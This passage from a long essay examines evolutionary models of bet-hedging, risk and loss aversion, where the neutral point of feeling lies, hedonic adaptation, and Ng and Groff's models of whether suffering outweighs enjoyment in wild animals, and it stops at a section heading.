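The classic case is the desert annual, whose seeds do not all sprout when it rains. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) worked out what fraction should germinate, given how much a plant yields in different years and how well dormant seeds survive.

Suppose that each seed that germinates yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a drought, that good years and droughts are equally likely, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If all the seeds germinate, the arithmetic mean of yearly growth is 5, but the first drought ends the lineage. If half germinate, the lineage grows by a factor of 5.45 in a good year and shrinks to 0.45 times its size in a drought, for a geometric mean of about 1.57. The geometric mean is highest when about 45% of the seeds germinate. If four years in five are good, the best fraction rises to about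 78%.

In this example, a dormant seed leaves an average of 0.9 successors a year, while a seed that germinates leaves 5. Selection can still favour a gene that keeps more than half its carriers dormant. Dormancy doesn't benefit the individual seed, but it helps the lineage survive bad years.

Spreading risk counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the average number of surviving offspring. Starrfelt and Kokko mention frogs that laid their eggs in several nests and had more surviving offspring on average than frogs that used one, so these frogs were not bet-hedging.

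### Shared luck and separate luck

Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated a choice between a safe and a risky way of life. The safe option always yields 1.8 offspring. The risky one yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chance, for an arithmetic mean of 2.0. Its geometric mean is √(0.2 × 3.8), or about 0.87. (The approximation would give 1.19 and wrongly predict growth, because these swings are so large.)

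Which option wins depends on whether the carriers of the risky trait share their luck. If they do, the whole lineage multiplies by 3.8 in a good generation and by 0.2 in a bad one. If there are many carriers and their luck is independent, about half do well and half do badly each generation, so the lineage reliably doubles.

| Option | Typical growth per generation | Descendants per founder after ten generations |
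|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.8 | 357 |
| Risky, shared luck | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Risky, separate luck | 2.0 | 1,024 |

The figure of 0.25 is for five good generations and five bad ones. A risky lineage with shared luck needs at least eight good generations out of ten to overtake the safe one, which has about a 5% chance of happening. Yet its *expected* number of descendants is still 1,024 per founder, the same as with separate luck. Well over half of that expected number comes from the case where all ten generations are good, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance and gives each founder about 628,000 descendants.

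The average can therefore grow while almost every lineage shrinks. Okabe and Yoshimura write in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022) that the most convincing argument for using the geometric mean is Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 proof that a population with a geometric mean growth rate below 1 will almost certainly go extinct in the long term.

Haaland and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 individuals for 2,000 seasons, with a gene that set how often its carrier took the risky option. When individuals made only one choice before breeding, the safe option prevailed if luck was closely correlated between individuals. When the correlation was low, the risky option spread, even though half the population left hardly any offspring each season.

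More choices per lifetime also favoured risk, because good and bad results within one life add up before anything is multiplied. Even when all carriers share the same luck at every choice, the geometric mean of the risky option, divided by the number of choices, approaches its arithmetic mean of 2.0:

| Choices before breeding | Risky option, shared luck | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
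| 2 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.8 |

In the simulations, animals that made ten choices took the risky option nearly every time, however closely their luck was correlated. Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to shape everyday decisions about where to feed, which an animal makes thousands of times. They expect it to matter for decisions an animal makes once or a few times, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay.

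In another version of their model, animals with low energy reserves could gamble to improve them, which raised their expected fitness by about 5–10%. Cautious animals then won out only if they made one or perhaps two choices in a lifetime, and if both their reserves and their luck were closely correlated with other animals'. When animals differ in other ways, some of those with a risky trait usually survive a bad season.

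### Why a predator does not multiply a lineage by zero

The offspring of all a gene's carriers are added together within each generation, and only the totals are multiplied across generations. A cheetah kills one carrier at a time. A gazelle's death ends its own reproduction and lowers its generation's total, but it does not reduce the product to zero as long as other carriers reproduce. Selection therefore does not treat a fatal mistake as infinitely bad.

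Suppose a bold trait brings 2% more offspring but a 1% chance of dying before breeding. If a thousand carriers each take this risk separately, about ten of them die, and the lineage still grows about 1% faster per generation than its rivals (0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098). If instead there is a 1% chance in each generation that a single disaster kills all the carriers, the lineage has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 generations, however many extra offspring the trait brings.

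*A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, which concerns a choice young roundworms make about how to develop, makes the same distinction. Risking an individual's death can be worthwhile if the possible gain is large enough, but when every worm faces identical conditions, it is never worthwhile to risk the extinction of the whole population.

The argument about remaining reproductive value is unaffected, because it compares expected numbers of offspring. But a gazelle's death usually counts as the loss of exactly the offspring it would have had, with nothing added because death is irreversible.

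Natural selection can also favor caution without bet-hedging. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, distinguish bet-hedging from *insurance*, which raises an animal's own expected fitness. A small bird in winter is more agile when light, but it starves overnight if it has stored too little fat. Because a slight shortage of fat can be fatal and a slight excess does only a little harm, the bird should carry more than it needs on an average night, and more still when the weather is unpredictable. Running from a harmless rustle is the same kind of insurance for an impala.

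Multiplication matters when dangers are shared, as with droughts, hard winters and epidemics. Relatives who live in the same valley share much of their luck, and identical digital copies with the same flaw might share even more. But few real dangers are entirely shared or entirely separate. A drought may spare the animals nearest a river, and a predator that learns to hunt in one place may kill several members of a family.

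### Aversion to two kinds of risk

The economist Arthur Robson shows in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) that in a fixed environment, selection favours individuals who maximise their expected number of offspring. In a changing environment, it favours individuals who are more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to risks that strike each of them independently.

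According to Heller and Nehama, selection should make individuals value outcomes *linearly* when the risk is their own, so that losing one offspring counts as much as gaining one. When everyone shares the risk, individuals should value outcomes *logarithmically*, which makes losses count for more. For an individual with two offspring, losing one would then be about 1.7 times as bad as gaining one is good, and losing both would be infinitely bad.

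*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* further divides shared risk into variations that change birth and death rates, and natural disasters that reduce the population all at once. Evolution favours valuing these two kinds of risk separately and adding the results.

Judging by behaviour, a gazelle seems to fear a cheetah more than a drought, although it would fear the drought more if fear followed this mathematics and both posed the same risk to its life. It flees a cheetah at full speed, while a drought affects it mainly through hunger and thirst, which it would need to feel even if it were the only animal going without. The strongest fear responses seem to be to the kind of danger that selection averages arithmetically.

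### When individual luck does matter

Individual risks average out only if enough individuals take them. Starrfelt and Kokko compare a mother who lays two eggs in one nest with a mother who lays them in separate nests. Each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. Both mothers average one surviving chick, but the mother with one nest always has either none or two, so her results vary more.

Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, states a rule that John Gillespie found in 1974 for such cases:

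effective fitness = mean − variance ÷ population size.

The variance is 1 for the mother with one nest and 0.5 for the mother with two. In a population of 10, their effective fitnesses are 0.90 and 0.95, a considerable difference. In a population of 10,000, the difference is only 0.00005, so even a little extra effort in building a second nest would cancel the advantage.

Even in a large population, individuals may compete only in small groups. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) describes a model in which a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place, with chances proportional to their fitness. The number of neighbours then matters, rather than the size of the whole population.

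Suppose individuals compete for one place, and each one's chance of filling it is proportional to its fitness. A risky individual is equally likely to have a fitness of 0 or 2, and every safe individual has a fitness of 1. Against one safe rival, the risky individual fills the place two-thirds of the time when it is lucky and never when it is not, so its overall chance is one in three instead of one in two. Against 100 safe rivals, its chance is 1 in 102 instead of 1 in 101. The loss is smaller against many rivals because doubling its fitness nearly doubles a chance of about 1%, but raises a 50% chance only to 67%.

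Individual risk could therefore have had some effect on species that lived and competed in small groups, as human ancestors may have. That effect would penalize uncertainty in general rather than death in particular.

### Limits of the geometric mean

A higher geometric mean growth rate does not always mean a better chance of long-term survival, though biologists often treat it that way. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 whose growth rate switched at random between two values. Three of these populations had the same geometric mean of 0.775, with growth rates of 0.8 and 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0, or 0.5 and 1.2. After about 15 generations, the most variable of the three was the most likely to survive.

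All three populations were shrinking. A population that shrinks steadily is sure to die out at a predictable time, but a run of good years may keep a widely fluctuating one alive for longer.

Okabe and colleagues also simulated the dry-year and wet-year specialists and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture survived better for about the first 30 generations, but after 40 the wet-year specialist did better, though the difference was so small that it took a million simulations to confirm. This result challenges the original argument for bet-hedging less than they suggest, because they treat figures such as 0.6 and 1 as actual growth rates, so every type eventually dies out. In Starrfelt and Kokko's version, the figures are relative and the plants could all be thriving. The simulations do not cover populations whose geometric mean growth rate is above 1.

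In growing populations, maximizing the chance of survival can require more caution than maximizing the geometric mean does. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022) consider a cabbage butterfly that divides its eggs between a rich habitat, where grazing animals sometimes destroy them, and a poor but safe one. The growth rate in the rich habitat is 5 with probability 2/3 and 0.005 with probability 1/3. In the poor habitat it is always 0.7.

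| Aim | Share of eggs in the rich habitat |
|---|---|
| Highest arithmetic mean | 100% |
| Highest geometric mean | 62% |
| Lowest long-term chance of extinction | 41% |

Swings in growth rate endanger a lineage that would otherwise grow, but help one that would otherwise die out. Okabe and Yoshimura capture both effects by dividing the mean of the log growth rate by its standard deviation. More variation lowers this ratio when the mean is positive and raises it when the mean is negative.

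Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found that the same bet-hedging trait can be harmful in a small population and beneficial in a large one. They used realistic figures for an annual poppy and for *Salmonella* bacteria that survive antibiotics. This is probably because chance settles the fate of a new trait quickly in a small population, often before the rare disaster that the trait protects against has happened. Proulx and Day had also warned that the geometric mean gives an incomplete picture when populations are finite.

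These results don't change the basic point that a lineage with no survivors cannot recover. But they make it harder to say how much caution selection should have produced, even towards shared dangers.

### Evolutionary models of loss aversion

Several researchers have used related mathematics to explain why people avoid gambles. Their models differ in what the gambler stands to lose and whether the outcomes add or multiply.

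*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), by Arend Hintze and colleagues, examines a choice that an individual makes only once, between a certain payoff and a risky one with the same average. Because the choice is not repeated, multiplication over successive gambles cannot explain a preference for either payoff. They found that simulated individuals still evolved to prefer the certain payoff if they lived in populations of fewer than about 1,000 or in groups of about 150 or fewer, as Gillespie's rule would lead us to expect.

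The model explains why someone might refuse a fair gamble, but loss-averse people also refuse gambles that are profitable on average, such as a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. Hintze and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution favours the risky choice when it has the higher payoff. Also, both outcomes of the gamble in their own model are gains, so the choice cannot show loss aversion.

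The political scientists Rose McDermott, James Fowler and Oleg Smirnov (2008) instead considered an animal that must find enough food to survive. Suppose it needs 10 units to last the night. Given a choice between a certain 12 units and an even chance of 8 or 16, it should take the 12, because the gamble would kill it half the time. Given a choice between a certain 8 and an even chance of 4 or 12, it should gamble, because 8 units are too few to survive on. This matches the reflection effect, in which people tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses. Haaland and colleagues report that experiments on animals have largely supported such predictions, though the results are inconsistent.

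The same example can produce extreme loss aversion. An animal with exactly 10 units should refuse an even chance of winning 20 units or losing 1, since the extra food would not make it safer that night and the loss would kill it. But an animal with 50 units should accept. The model therefore predicts strong loss aversion only in animals near the minimum they need, whereas people in experiments turn down small bets that could not ruin them. To explain this, the model needs a further assumption, perhaps that people inherited a rule of thumb from ancestors who were often close to starvation.

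The physicist Ole Peters has studied gambles that multiply a player's wealth. In his best-known example, a coin toss raises the player's entire wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round, but a player who starts with $100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with $90. It may therefore be sensible to refuse to play many rounds.

If people valued money logarithmically, as this reasoning suggests, losses would count for more than equal gains, but only slightly when the stakes were small. A loss would count 1.01 times as much as a gain for someone betting 1% of their wealth, and 1.1 times as much for someone betting 10%. The ratio reaches 1.31, the lowest of the published estimates discussed earlier, when a person stakes about 27% of their wealth, and it reaches 2 only at 62%. For most people, a $20 laboratory bet is a far smaller share of their wealth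 than either of these, so multiplication of wealth explains hardly any of the loss aversion psychologists have measured.

It is also unclear whether a gambler should maximise the geometric mean. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that this is best only for investors with one particular attitude to risk, and that the case for the geometric mean is much stronger in population biology. A population's size depends on the product of its past growth rates, whereas a gambler can stop playing or stake only part of their money.

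*Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* comes closest to describing how an individual mind could account for the danger of zeros. In its model, people cannot track fitness directly and rely on quicker signals, such as how much they consume. To do well in an unpredictable environment, they have to act as if bad outcomes were more probable than they are, because growth multiplies and a single zero would wipe out everything. This adjustment affects how likely an outcome seems, so someone could overestimate the chance of a famine without finding hunger any more unpleasant.

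These models describe choices and include no quantity for how anything feels. An economist's *utility* is a number that represents which options someone would choose. Robson (2001) separates the question of whether utility is hedonic, meaning a matter of pleasure and pain, from the question of why people should have utility functions at all. Desert plants hedge their bets by leaving seeds in the soil, and Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which pea plants responded to risk. A logarithmic scale also could not measure feeling throughout its range, because it assigns an infinitely bad value to zero and no nervous system can produce an infinitely bad feeling.

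## Where natural selection sets the neutral point of feeling

Comparing losses with gains requires a reference point. The writer Katja Grace shows why the choice of point matters with the example of an animal that meets a snake. If a bite would leave the animal 100 units worse off than walking past safely, then avoiding the bite is worth the same 100 units. The bad outcome looks bigger only because we treat safety as normal.

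Grace thinks the most obvious candidate for the *neutral point*, the level that feels neither good nor bad, is whatever the animal expects. Suppose the snake bites 1 in 100 of the animals that pass it, and that feelings are proportional to the distance from the neutral point:

| Neutral point | Safe walk (99 in 100) | Bite (1 in 100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bite | +100 | 0 | +99 |
| The average outcome | +1 | −99 | 0 |
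| The usual outcome | 0 | −100 | −1 |

The two outcomes differ by 100 in every row, so an animal that prefers the higher number makes the same choices wherever the neutral point is. When the neutral point is the average outcome, the worst experience is 99 times as strong as the best, but good and bad experiences cancel out on average.

They cancel because differences from an average always add up to zero. The same is true of the bull elephant seal discussed earlier, but his rare outcome is the good one, and winning a harem is four times as far above his average prospects as losing is below them.

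If Grace is right, bad experiences could be far more intense than good ones without making life bad overall. But for good and bad feelings to cancel exactly, their strength has to be proportional to the distance from the average. If feelings grew only with the square root of that distance, the bite would feel about ten times as strong as a safe walk, and the average feeling would be +0.89 rather than zero.

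### A happiness scale with limited room

Grace leaves open why animals would measure good and bad from their expectations. The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offer a reason in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions, which works best when it adjusts to the range of available outcomes.

In their model, a hunter-gatherer looks for fruit. The amount gathered depends on a choice, such as which tree to climb, and on luck, which might follow a bell curve. Happiness depends on the amount, and the gatherer tries to choose the tree with the highest expected happiness. Natural selection favours whichever happiness function brings in the most fruit.

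The model has two constraints. Happiness must stay between a minimum and a maximum, which Rayo and Becker label 0 and 1, and the gatherer cannot notice differences in expected happiness smaller than some amount ε (epsilon). Neither constraint would matter much alone, because a gatherer who noticed every difference could use a scale of any size, and an unlimited scale could make every difference noticeable. Together, the constraints let happiness rise steeply only over part of its range.

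The best function *V* is the one that most clearly separates the best choice from a slightly worse one. It maximises

∫ *V*(*y*) × [*f*(*y* | best choice) − *f*(*y* | slightly worse choice)] d*y*,

where *y* is the amount of fruit and *f* is how likely each choice makes that amount. *V* should therefore be 1 for every amount that the best choice makes more likely, and 0 for every other amount. With luck of this kind, the two curves cross only once, so happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at a single amount. As ε shrinks, the jump moves towards the amount that the best choice yields on average.

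For example, suppose the best tree yields 10 kilos on average and the next best 9, with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilos, the trees would differ in expected happiness by 0.05. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilos, they would differ by about 0.20. But in a richer forest, where the trees average 16 and 15 kilos, a jump at 9.5 would leave a difference of 0.002, because either tree would nearly always yield more than 9.5 kilos. To keep the difference large, the jump has to move as the gatherer's prospects change.

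A gatherer judges today's harvest against yesterday's when yesterday's is the best guide to today's, and also against the neighbours' harvests when the neighbours share the same weather. Happiness then depends on luck, and its expected level stays the same however rich the gatherer becomes.

This explains why happiness might be most sensitive around expected outcomes, but not why those outcomes feel neutral. The 0 and 1 are only labels, and a scale that ran from mild to intense pleasure would guide the gatherer equally well. The basic model also doesn't explain agony, because in it a slightly disappointing harvest feels as bad as no harvest.

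In an appendix to their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker add a neutral level of happiness and assume that departures from it harm the body. If the harm rises with the square of the departure and luck follows a bell curve, happiness is proportional to how far the harvest is above or below expectations. Good and bad then cancel out, as Grace suggested. But they assume that a neutral level exists and that departures in both directions do equal harm. In *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best*, Herold and Netzer (2011) likewise assume a value of zero at the reference point.

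### Common outcomes and costly mistakes

Arthur Robson proposed a related model in 2001. In it, an animal chooses between two options but can tell only which of several bands each one falls into. If both fall into the same band, it guesses, and is wrong half the time. With one boundary, the animal makes the fewest errors (25%) if the boundary is at the median, so that half of all outcomes lie above it. With nine boundaries, it makes the fewest errors (5%) if each band contains a tenth of all outcomes.

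Utility in this model is the number of boundaries an outcome exceeds, so it rises fastest where outcomes are most common. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare this to choosing the right range on a voltmeter. The needle hardly moves if the range is too high and sticks at the top if it is too low.

Robson's rule counts every mistake equally, but confusing two good meals matters less than confusing a stick with a snake. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) weights each mistake by the fitness it loses. The density of boundaries is then proportional to *f*^(2/3), where *f* is how common outcomes of that size are. If ordinary outcomes are 1,000 times as common as disasters, boundaries are 1,000 times as dense among ordinary outcomes as among disasters under Robson's rule, but only 100 times as dense under Netzer's.

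The two rules predict different peak intensities for good and bad experiences. If we scale utility from 0 to 1 and use very many boundaries, Robson's rule always gives an average of 0.5, so the best and worst outcomes are equally far from the average, however disastrous the worst one is. Under Netzer's rule, if outcomes become exponentially rarer the worse they are, the average is 0.6, so the worst outcome is 0.6 below the average and the best is 0.4 above it. The worst experience is then only 1.5 times as strong as the best, compared with 99 times in the snake example.

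Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, show how boundaries could adjust within a lifetime. Each time an outcome falls in the band between two neighboring boundaries, they move slightly closer together, so bands that receive many outcomes become narrower. In a simulation by Robson and Robalino, the average outcome suddenly rises from 0.5 to 0.83. With their nine boundaries, average utility should jump from 0.5 to about 0.87, but it then falls back as the boundaries adjust.

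If conditions keep changing in the same direction, the boundaries never fully catch up, so average utility stays higher while outcomes improve and lower while they worsen. By this logic, a slowly starving animal would feel worse than neutral on average, even though its expectations were falling too.

### A robot paid in chocolate and coal

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, uses a simpler example to ask where the neutral point should be. A robot brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of litter a day, each equally often. Its owner rewards it with chocolates and punishes it with lumps of coal. Each costs a dollar, and the robot dislikes a lump of coal exactly as much as it likes a chocolate. Only the differences between rewards affect what it learns, so the owner can save money by choosing the neutral point well:

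| Neutral point | Rewards for 10, 11 and 13 pieces | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pieces | +10, +11, +13 | $11.33 | +11.33 |
| 10 pieces | 0, +1, +3 | $1.33 | +1.33 |
| 11 pieces (median) | −1, 0, +2 | $1.00 | +0.33 |
| 11.33 pieces (mean) | −1.33, −0.33, +1.67 | $1.11 | 0 |

Setting the neutral point at the median takes the fewest resources. The robot's life is then slightly good overall, because its best days are further above the median than its worst days are below it. If it brought home 8, 10 or 11 pieces instead, its average reward would be −0.33. Similarly, the median outcome for the animal that passes the snake is a safe walk, so a safe walk would feel neutral and the animal's experiences would average −1.

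The result depends on how the resources needed to produce a reward increase with its strength. If they increase with the square of the strength, the neutral point that uses the fewest resources is the mean, and good and bad cancel out. If they increase with the cube, the neutral point that uses the fewest resources makes a safe walk feel like +9.1 and a bite like −90.9, for an average of +8.1. The total can therefore be negative, zero or positive when disasters are rare, and nobody knows which of these rules, if any, describes the resources a brain uses to produce feelings.

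### Getting used to good and bad fortune

If the neutral point follows expectations, people should get used to lasting changes in their lives. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define the term as a reduction in the emotional intensity of favourable and unfavourable circumstances. They review evidence on adaptation to noise, imprisonment, food and increases in wealth, among other things.

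Rutledge and colleagues studied faster changes in happiness during a gambling game. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites their finding that recent surprises strongly predicted how happy players felt. But *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) shows that total winnings predicted happiness almost as well as the Rutledge model did, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.60 respectively. Players' expected winnings were close to zero, so wins and pleasant surprises were nearly the same thing.

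People often fail to foresee that their feelings will adjust to new circumstances. For example, they expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that this mistake can be useful, because people who foresaw the adjustment might make worse choices.

But adaptation is far from complete. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted fully to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* reports that, among Australians followed from 2001 to 2013, people recovered quickly from brief disabilities, but those with severe disabilities lasting three years or more showed little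 recovery even after ten years.

People also seem to adapt poorly to chronic pain. In *The effect of chronic pain on life satisfaction*, McNamee and Mendolia (2014) found that chronic pain was strongly associated with low life satisfaction, and estimated that it would take about US$640 a day in extra income to make up for the pain. Such estimates come out high if extra income does little for satisfaction. In the British data in *Chronic pain*, people with chronic pain at 44 were slightly less satisfied at 46 and 50, even after adjusting for their earlier satisfaction. Other health problems may explain part of both results.

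The true amount of adaptation may be smaller still, because people can change how they use a rating scale. Someone who has become disabled might give a seven out of ten to a day they would once have given a five. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* looked for real adaptation in charts of people's satisfaction over ten years. Even with a very loose definition, it found only 147 possible cases among the 1,127 people whose satisfaction had changed enough to qualify.

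Grace also argues that pain does not simply follow personal expectations, since someone who has planned a visit to the dentist for months may find it traumatic even if it goes better than expected. Perhaps the neutral point is fairly stable and reflects the conditions in which a species evolved. Good and bad experiences could then have balanced in those conditions and become unequal since. Because people have mostly changed their surroundings in ways they like, Grace expects human life to be good overall by now, and animals' lives to be roughly neutral.

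This reasoning doesn't cover animals whose surroundings people have changed for other purposes, such as hens in battery cages. The economists' models also don't support it, since expectations in those models are a useful reference point only because they keep up with circumstances.

Everyday moods give some support to a neutral point at the average outcome. Most people feel mildly good when nothing much is happening. In the snake example, an uneventful walk feels like +1 if the neutral point is the average, which includes rare disasters, but like nothing if it is the usual outcome. The average therefore fits both the mild good mood and the stronger bad moments. But if good and bad always cancelled out within a life, everyone's long-run average would be zero. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports instead that the long-run levels of happiness to which people tend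 to return differ between individuals and are generally not neutral.

### Animals that die young

Grace suspects the balance might leave out animals that die almost immediately. Suppose each safe hour feels like +1, death feels like −99, and an animal has a 1% chance of dying in any hour. Animals then get 99 safe hours on average before they die, so the population's total is zero. But about 63% die sooner than that and have a negative total, which is offset by the positive totals of the minority that live longer.

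If the young have a 10% chance of dying each hour but inherit a neutral point suited to adults, they get only nine safe hours on average before they die, and their feelings add up to an average of −90. With a neutral point suited to their own risk, a safe hour would feel like +10 and death like −90, so the average total would be zero.

Selection might not produce that adjustment. Moving every feeling up or down by the same amount doesn't change which option an animal prefers, so it would affect survival only through side effects, such as the resources feelings use. If a fish is going to swallow a larva whatever the larva does, the larva's feelings make no difference to its survival. Grace's argument is therefore least reassuring about the animals whose early deaths are central to the dispute over wild lives.

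### Whether equal signals feel equal

Even if good and bad signals in the brain balanced exactly, good and bad experiences might not. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which monkeys received unexpected amounts of juice. The firing of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning, closely matched the utilities researchers had inferred from the monkeys' choices. But Robson and colleagues point out that these neurons respond when a reward is better than expected and do not directly reflect what it is like to consume it.

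Grace makes a similar point about effort. Good and bad emotions might use equal mental energy, but one might produce more of what we value per unit of energy than the other. If each unit of bad signal felt twice as strong as a unit of good signal, the average in the snake example would fall from 0 to −0.99.

Grace also questions the intuition that pleasure and pain are roughly equal. People may believe this because they find it hard to say which is greater, but two things can be hard to compare without being equal. For example, someone who cannot decide between two schools may still be undecided after one offers $10,000, and the schools cannot have been equally good both before and after the offer.

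## The biological cost of producing pleasure and suffering

The owner of the litter-collecting robot saved money by choosing carefully which result to treat as neutral. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) applied similar reasoning to animals. Feelings use energy and tissue, so selection should favour animals whose feelings guide them well without using too much of either. Ng tried to prove from this that animals suffer more in total than they enjoy. Ng and the economist Zach Groff corrected a mistake in the proof in 2019.

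Ng assumes that enjoyment and suffering both use up resources, and thinks this is why people feel neutral most of the time instead of ecstatic. In the French phone study, though, people reported neither positive nor negative emotions only 10% of the time. Ng also assumes that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before, and that suffering does not use much less than enjoyment of the same strength.

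These assumptions would explain why animals suffer at all, rather than just feeling more or less pleasure. Suppose a feeling uses resources equal to the square of its strength, and an animal fails as often as it succeeds. To make success feel 10 units better than failure, its brain could produce +10 for success and 0 for failure, using 100 units of resources for one success and one failure. Or it could produce +5 and −5, using 25 + 25 = 50 units.

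### Dividing a fixed budget

Ng simplifies each animal's life to one outcome, either success (surviving to breed) or failure, with *n* failures for every success. Let *E* be the enjoyment of a success and *S* the suffering of a failure, and let *C*ₑ and *C*ₛ be the resources that each uses.

The animal's motivation depends on the difference between the two outcomes, which is *E* + *S*. If some extra effort raises its chance of success by one percentage point, its expected feelings improve by 0.01 × (*E* + *S*), however many other animals fail. Ng therefore supposes that selection makes *E* + *S* as large as possible for a fixed total of resources:

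*C*ₑ + *n* × *C*ₛ = constant.

To find the best division, imagine taking a tiny amount of resources away from each failure. With ten failures per success, this frees ten times that amount for the success. If the division was already the best one, the enjoyment gained must exactly equal the suffering lost, so

*n* × *E*′ = *S*′,

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of resources would produce.

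Because of diminishing returns, *S*′ can be ten times *E*′ only if each failure receives far fewer resources than the success. Each failing animal then suffers less intensely than the successful one enjoys itself. The model therefore predicts that in species whose young mostly die, the best experiences are stronger than the worst. Most of the explanations in earlier sections are for the opposite pattern.

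The prediction reverses when failures are rare. For the animal that a snake bites once in 100 walks, *n* in the same equation is 1/99. If the resources a feeling uses rise with the square of its strength, the bite feels 99 times as strong as a safe walk, as it did when the neutral point was the average outcome. So if feelings do use resources this way, we should expect the most intense suffering to come from rare disasters.

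Ng thought that when most animals fail, total suffering, *nS*, would always exceed total enjoyment, *E*, because the weaker suffering of each failure could not offset the number of failures. He called this the *Buddhist premise*.

### The mistake in the proof

Ng drew this last step from a sketch of a curve with diminishing returns. It holds for that curve, but *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) shows that it fails for other curves with diminishing returns.

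In one counterexample, the strength of a feeling equals the resources spent on it raised to the power 3/4. If there are two failures per success and 18 units of resources, the best division gives 16 units to the success and 1 to each failure. The success then produces 8 units of enjoyment and each failure produces 1 unit of suffering, so total enjoyment is four times total suffering.

For any power *a* between 0 and 1, total suffering divided by total enjoyment is *n* raised to the power (1 − 2*a*) ÷ (1 − *a*). The result depends on whether *a* is below one half:

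| Power | Resources needed to double a feeling | One failure's suffering ÷ one success's enjoyment (10 failures per success) | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment (10 failures per success) | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment (1,000 failures per success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 times as much | 0.46 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 4 times as much | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 2.5 times as much | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

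When most animals fail to survive and reproduce, suffering outweighs enjoyment if doubling the intensity of a feeling takes more than four times the resources, and enjoyment outweighs suffering if it takes less than four times. A higher death rate among the young makes total welfare worse in the first case and better in the second.

Groff and Ng also give a condition for curves that do not follow a single power. Total suffering is greater when *nS* > *E*. Since *n* = *S*′ ÷ *E*′, this is the same as

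*S* × *S*′ > *E* × *E*′.

Each side is half the rate at which the square of the feeling grows with the resources it receives. Failures receive less than successes, so the inequality holds if this growth slows as resources increase, which means that the square is *concave*. Ng's proof assumed that the feeling itself was concave, but the conclusion follows only if its square is concave too, which is a stronger requirement. (Suffering may still predominate if the square is concave over only part of its range.) As Groff and Ng admit, biologists have no evidence on whether real feelings meet this requirement.

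### A logarithmic curve

Groff and Ng try out a curve in which a feeling's strength is the logarithm of one plus the resources used to produce it, in suitable units. They borrow it from the *Weber–Fechner law*, according to which how noticeable a difference is depends on its size relative to the things being compared. For example, the difference between lines of 100 and 110 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 10 and 11. Life satisfaction also seems to rise with the logarithm of income. Neither analogy is close, because line lengths and salaries are not resources that a brain uses to produce a feeling. In a talk about the paper, Groff calls the reasons for choosing this curve very speculative.

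The curve is almost straight for weak feelings and flattens for strong ones, so the balance depends on how many resources are available. If *M* is the average amount per animal, the best amount to use on each failure is

*C*ₛ = (*M* × (*n* + 1) − (*n* − 1)) ÷ 2*n*.

With ten failures per success, this gives:

| Average resources per animal | Used on each failure | Enjoyment of the one success | Total suffering of the ten failures |
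|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 4.1 | 18.0 |

Suffering overtakes enjoyment when *M* reaches about 1.35.

The formula would give −0.175 in the first row, but no feeling can use a negative amount of resources, so the animal does best by not suffering at all. This happens whenever *M* is below (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1), or about 0.82 in this example. Groff and Ng do not impose this lower limit of zero, so their equation for the balance implies that animals with no resources would still have a net enjoyment of 0.7 each. When nearly all the young die, their equation also allows substantial average enjoyment for small values of *M*. With the limit in place, that average shrinks towards zero as failures become more common.

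Groff and Ng tentatively suggest that a larger *M* might correspond to more intense experiences, in which case animals with intense feelings would be more likely to suffer on balance. But they note that a larger animal may need more resources to produce the same feeling, which could cancel the effect.

### Species with many young

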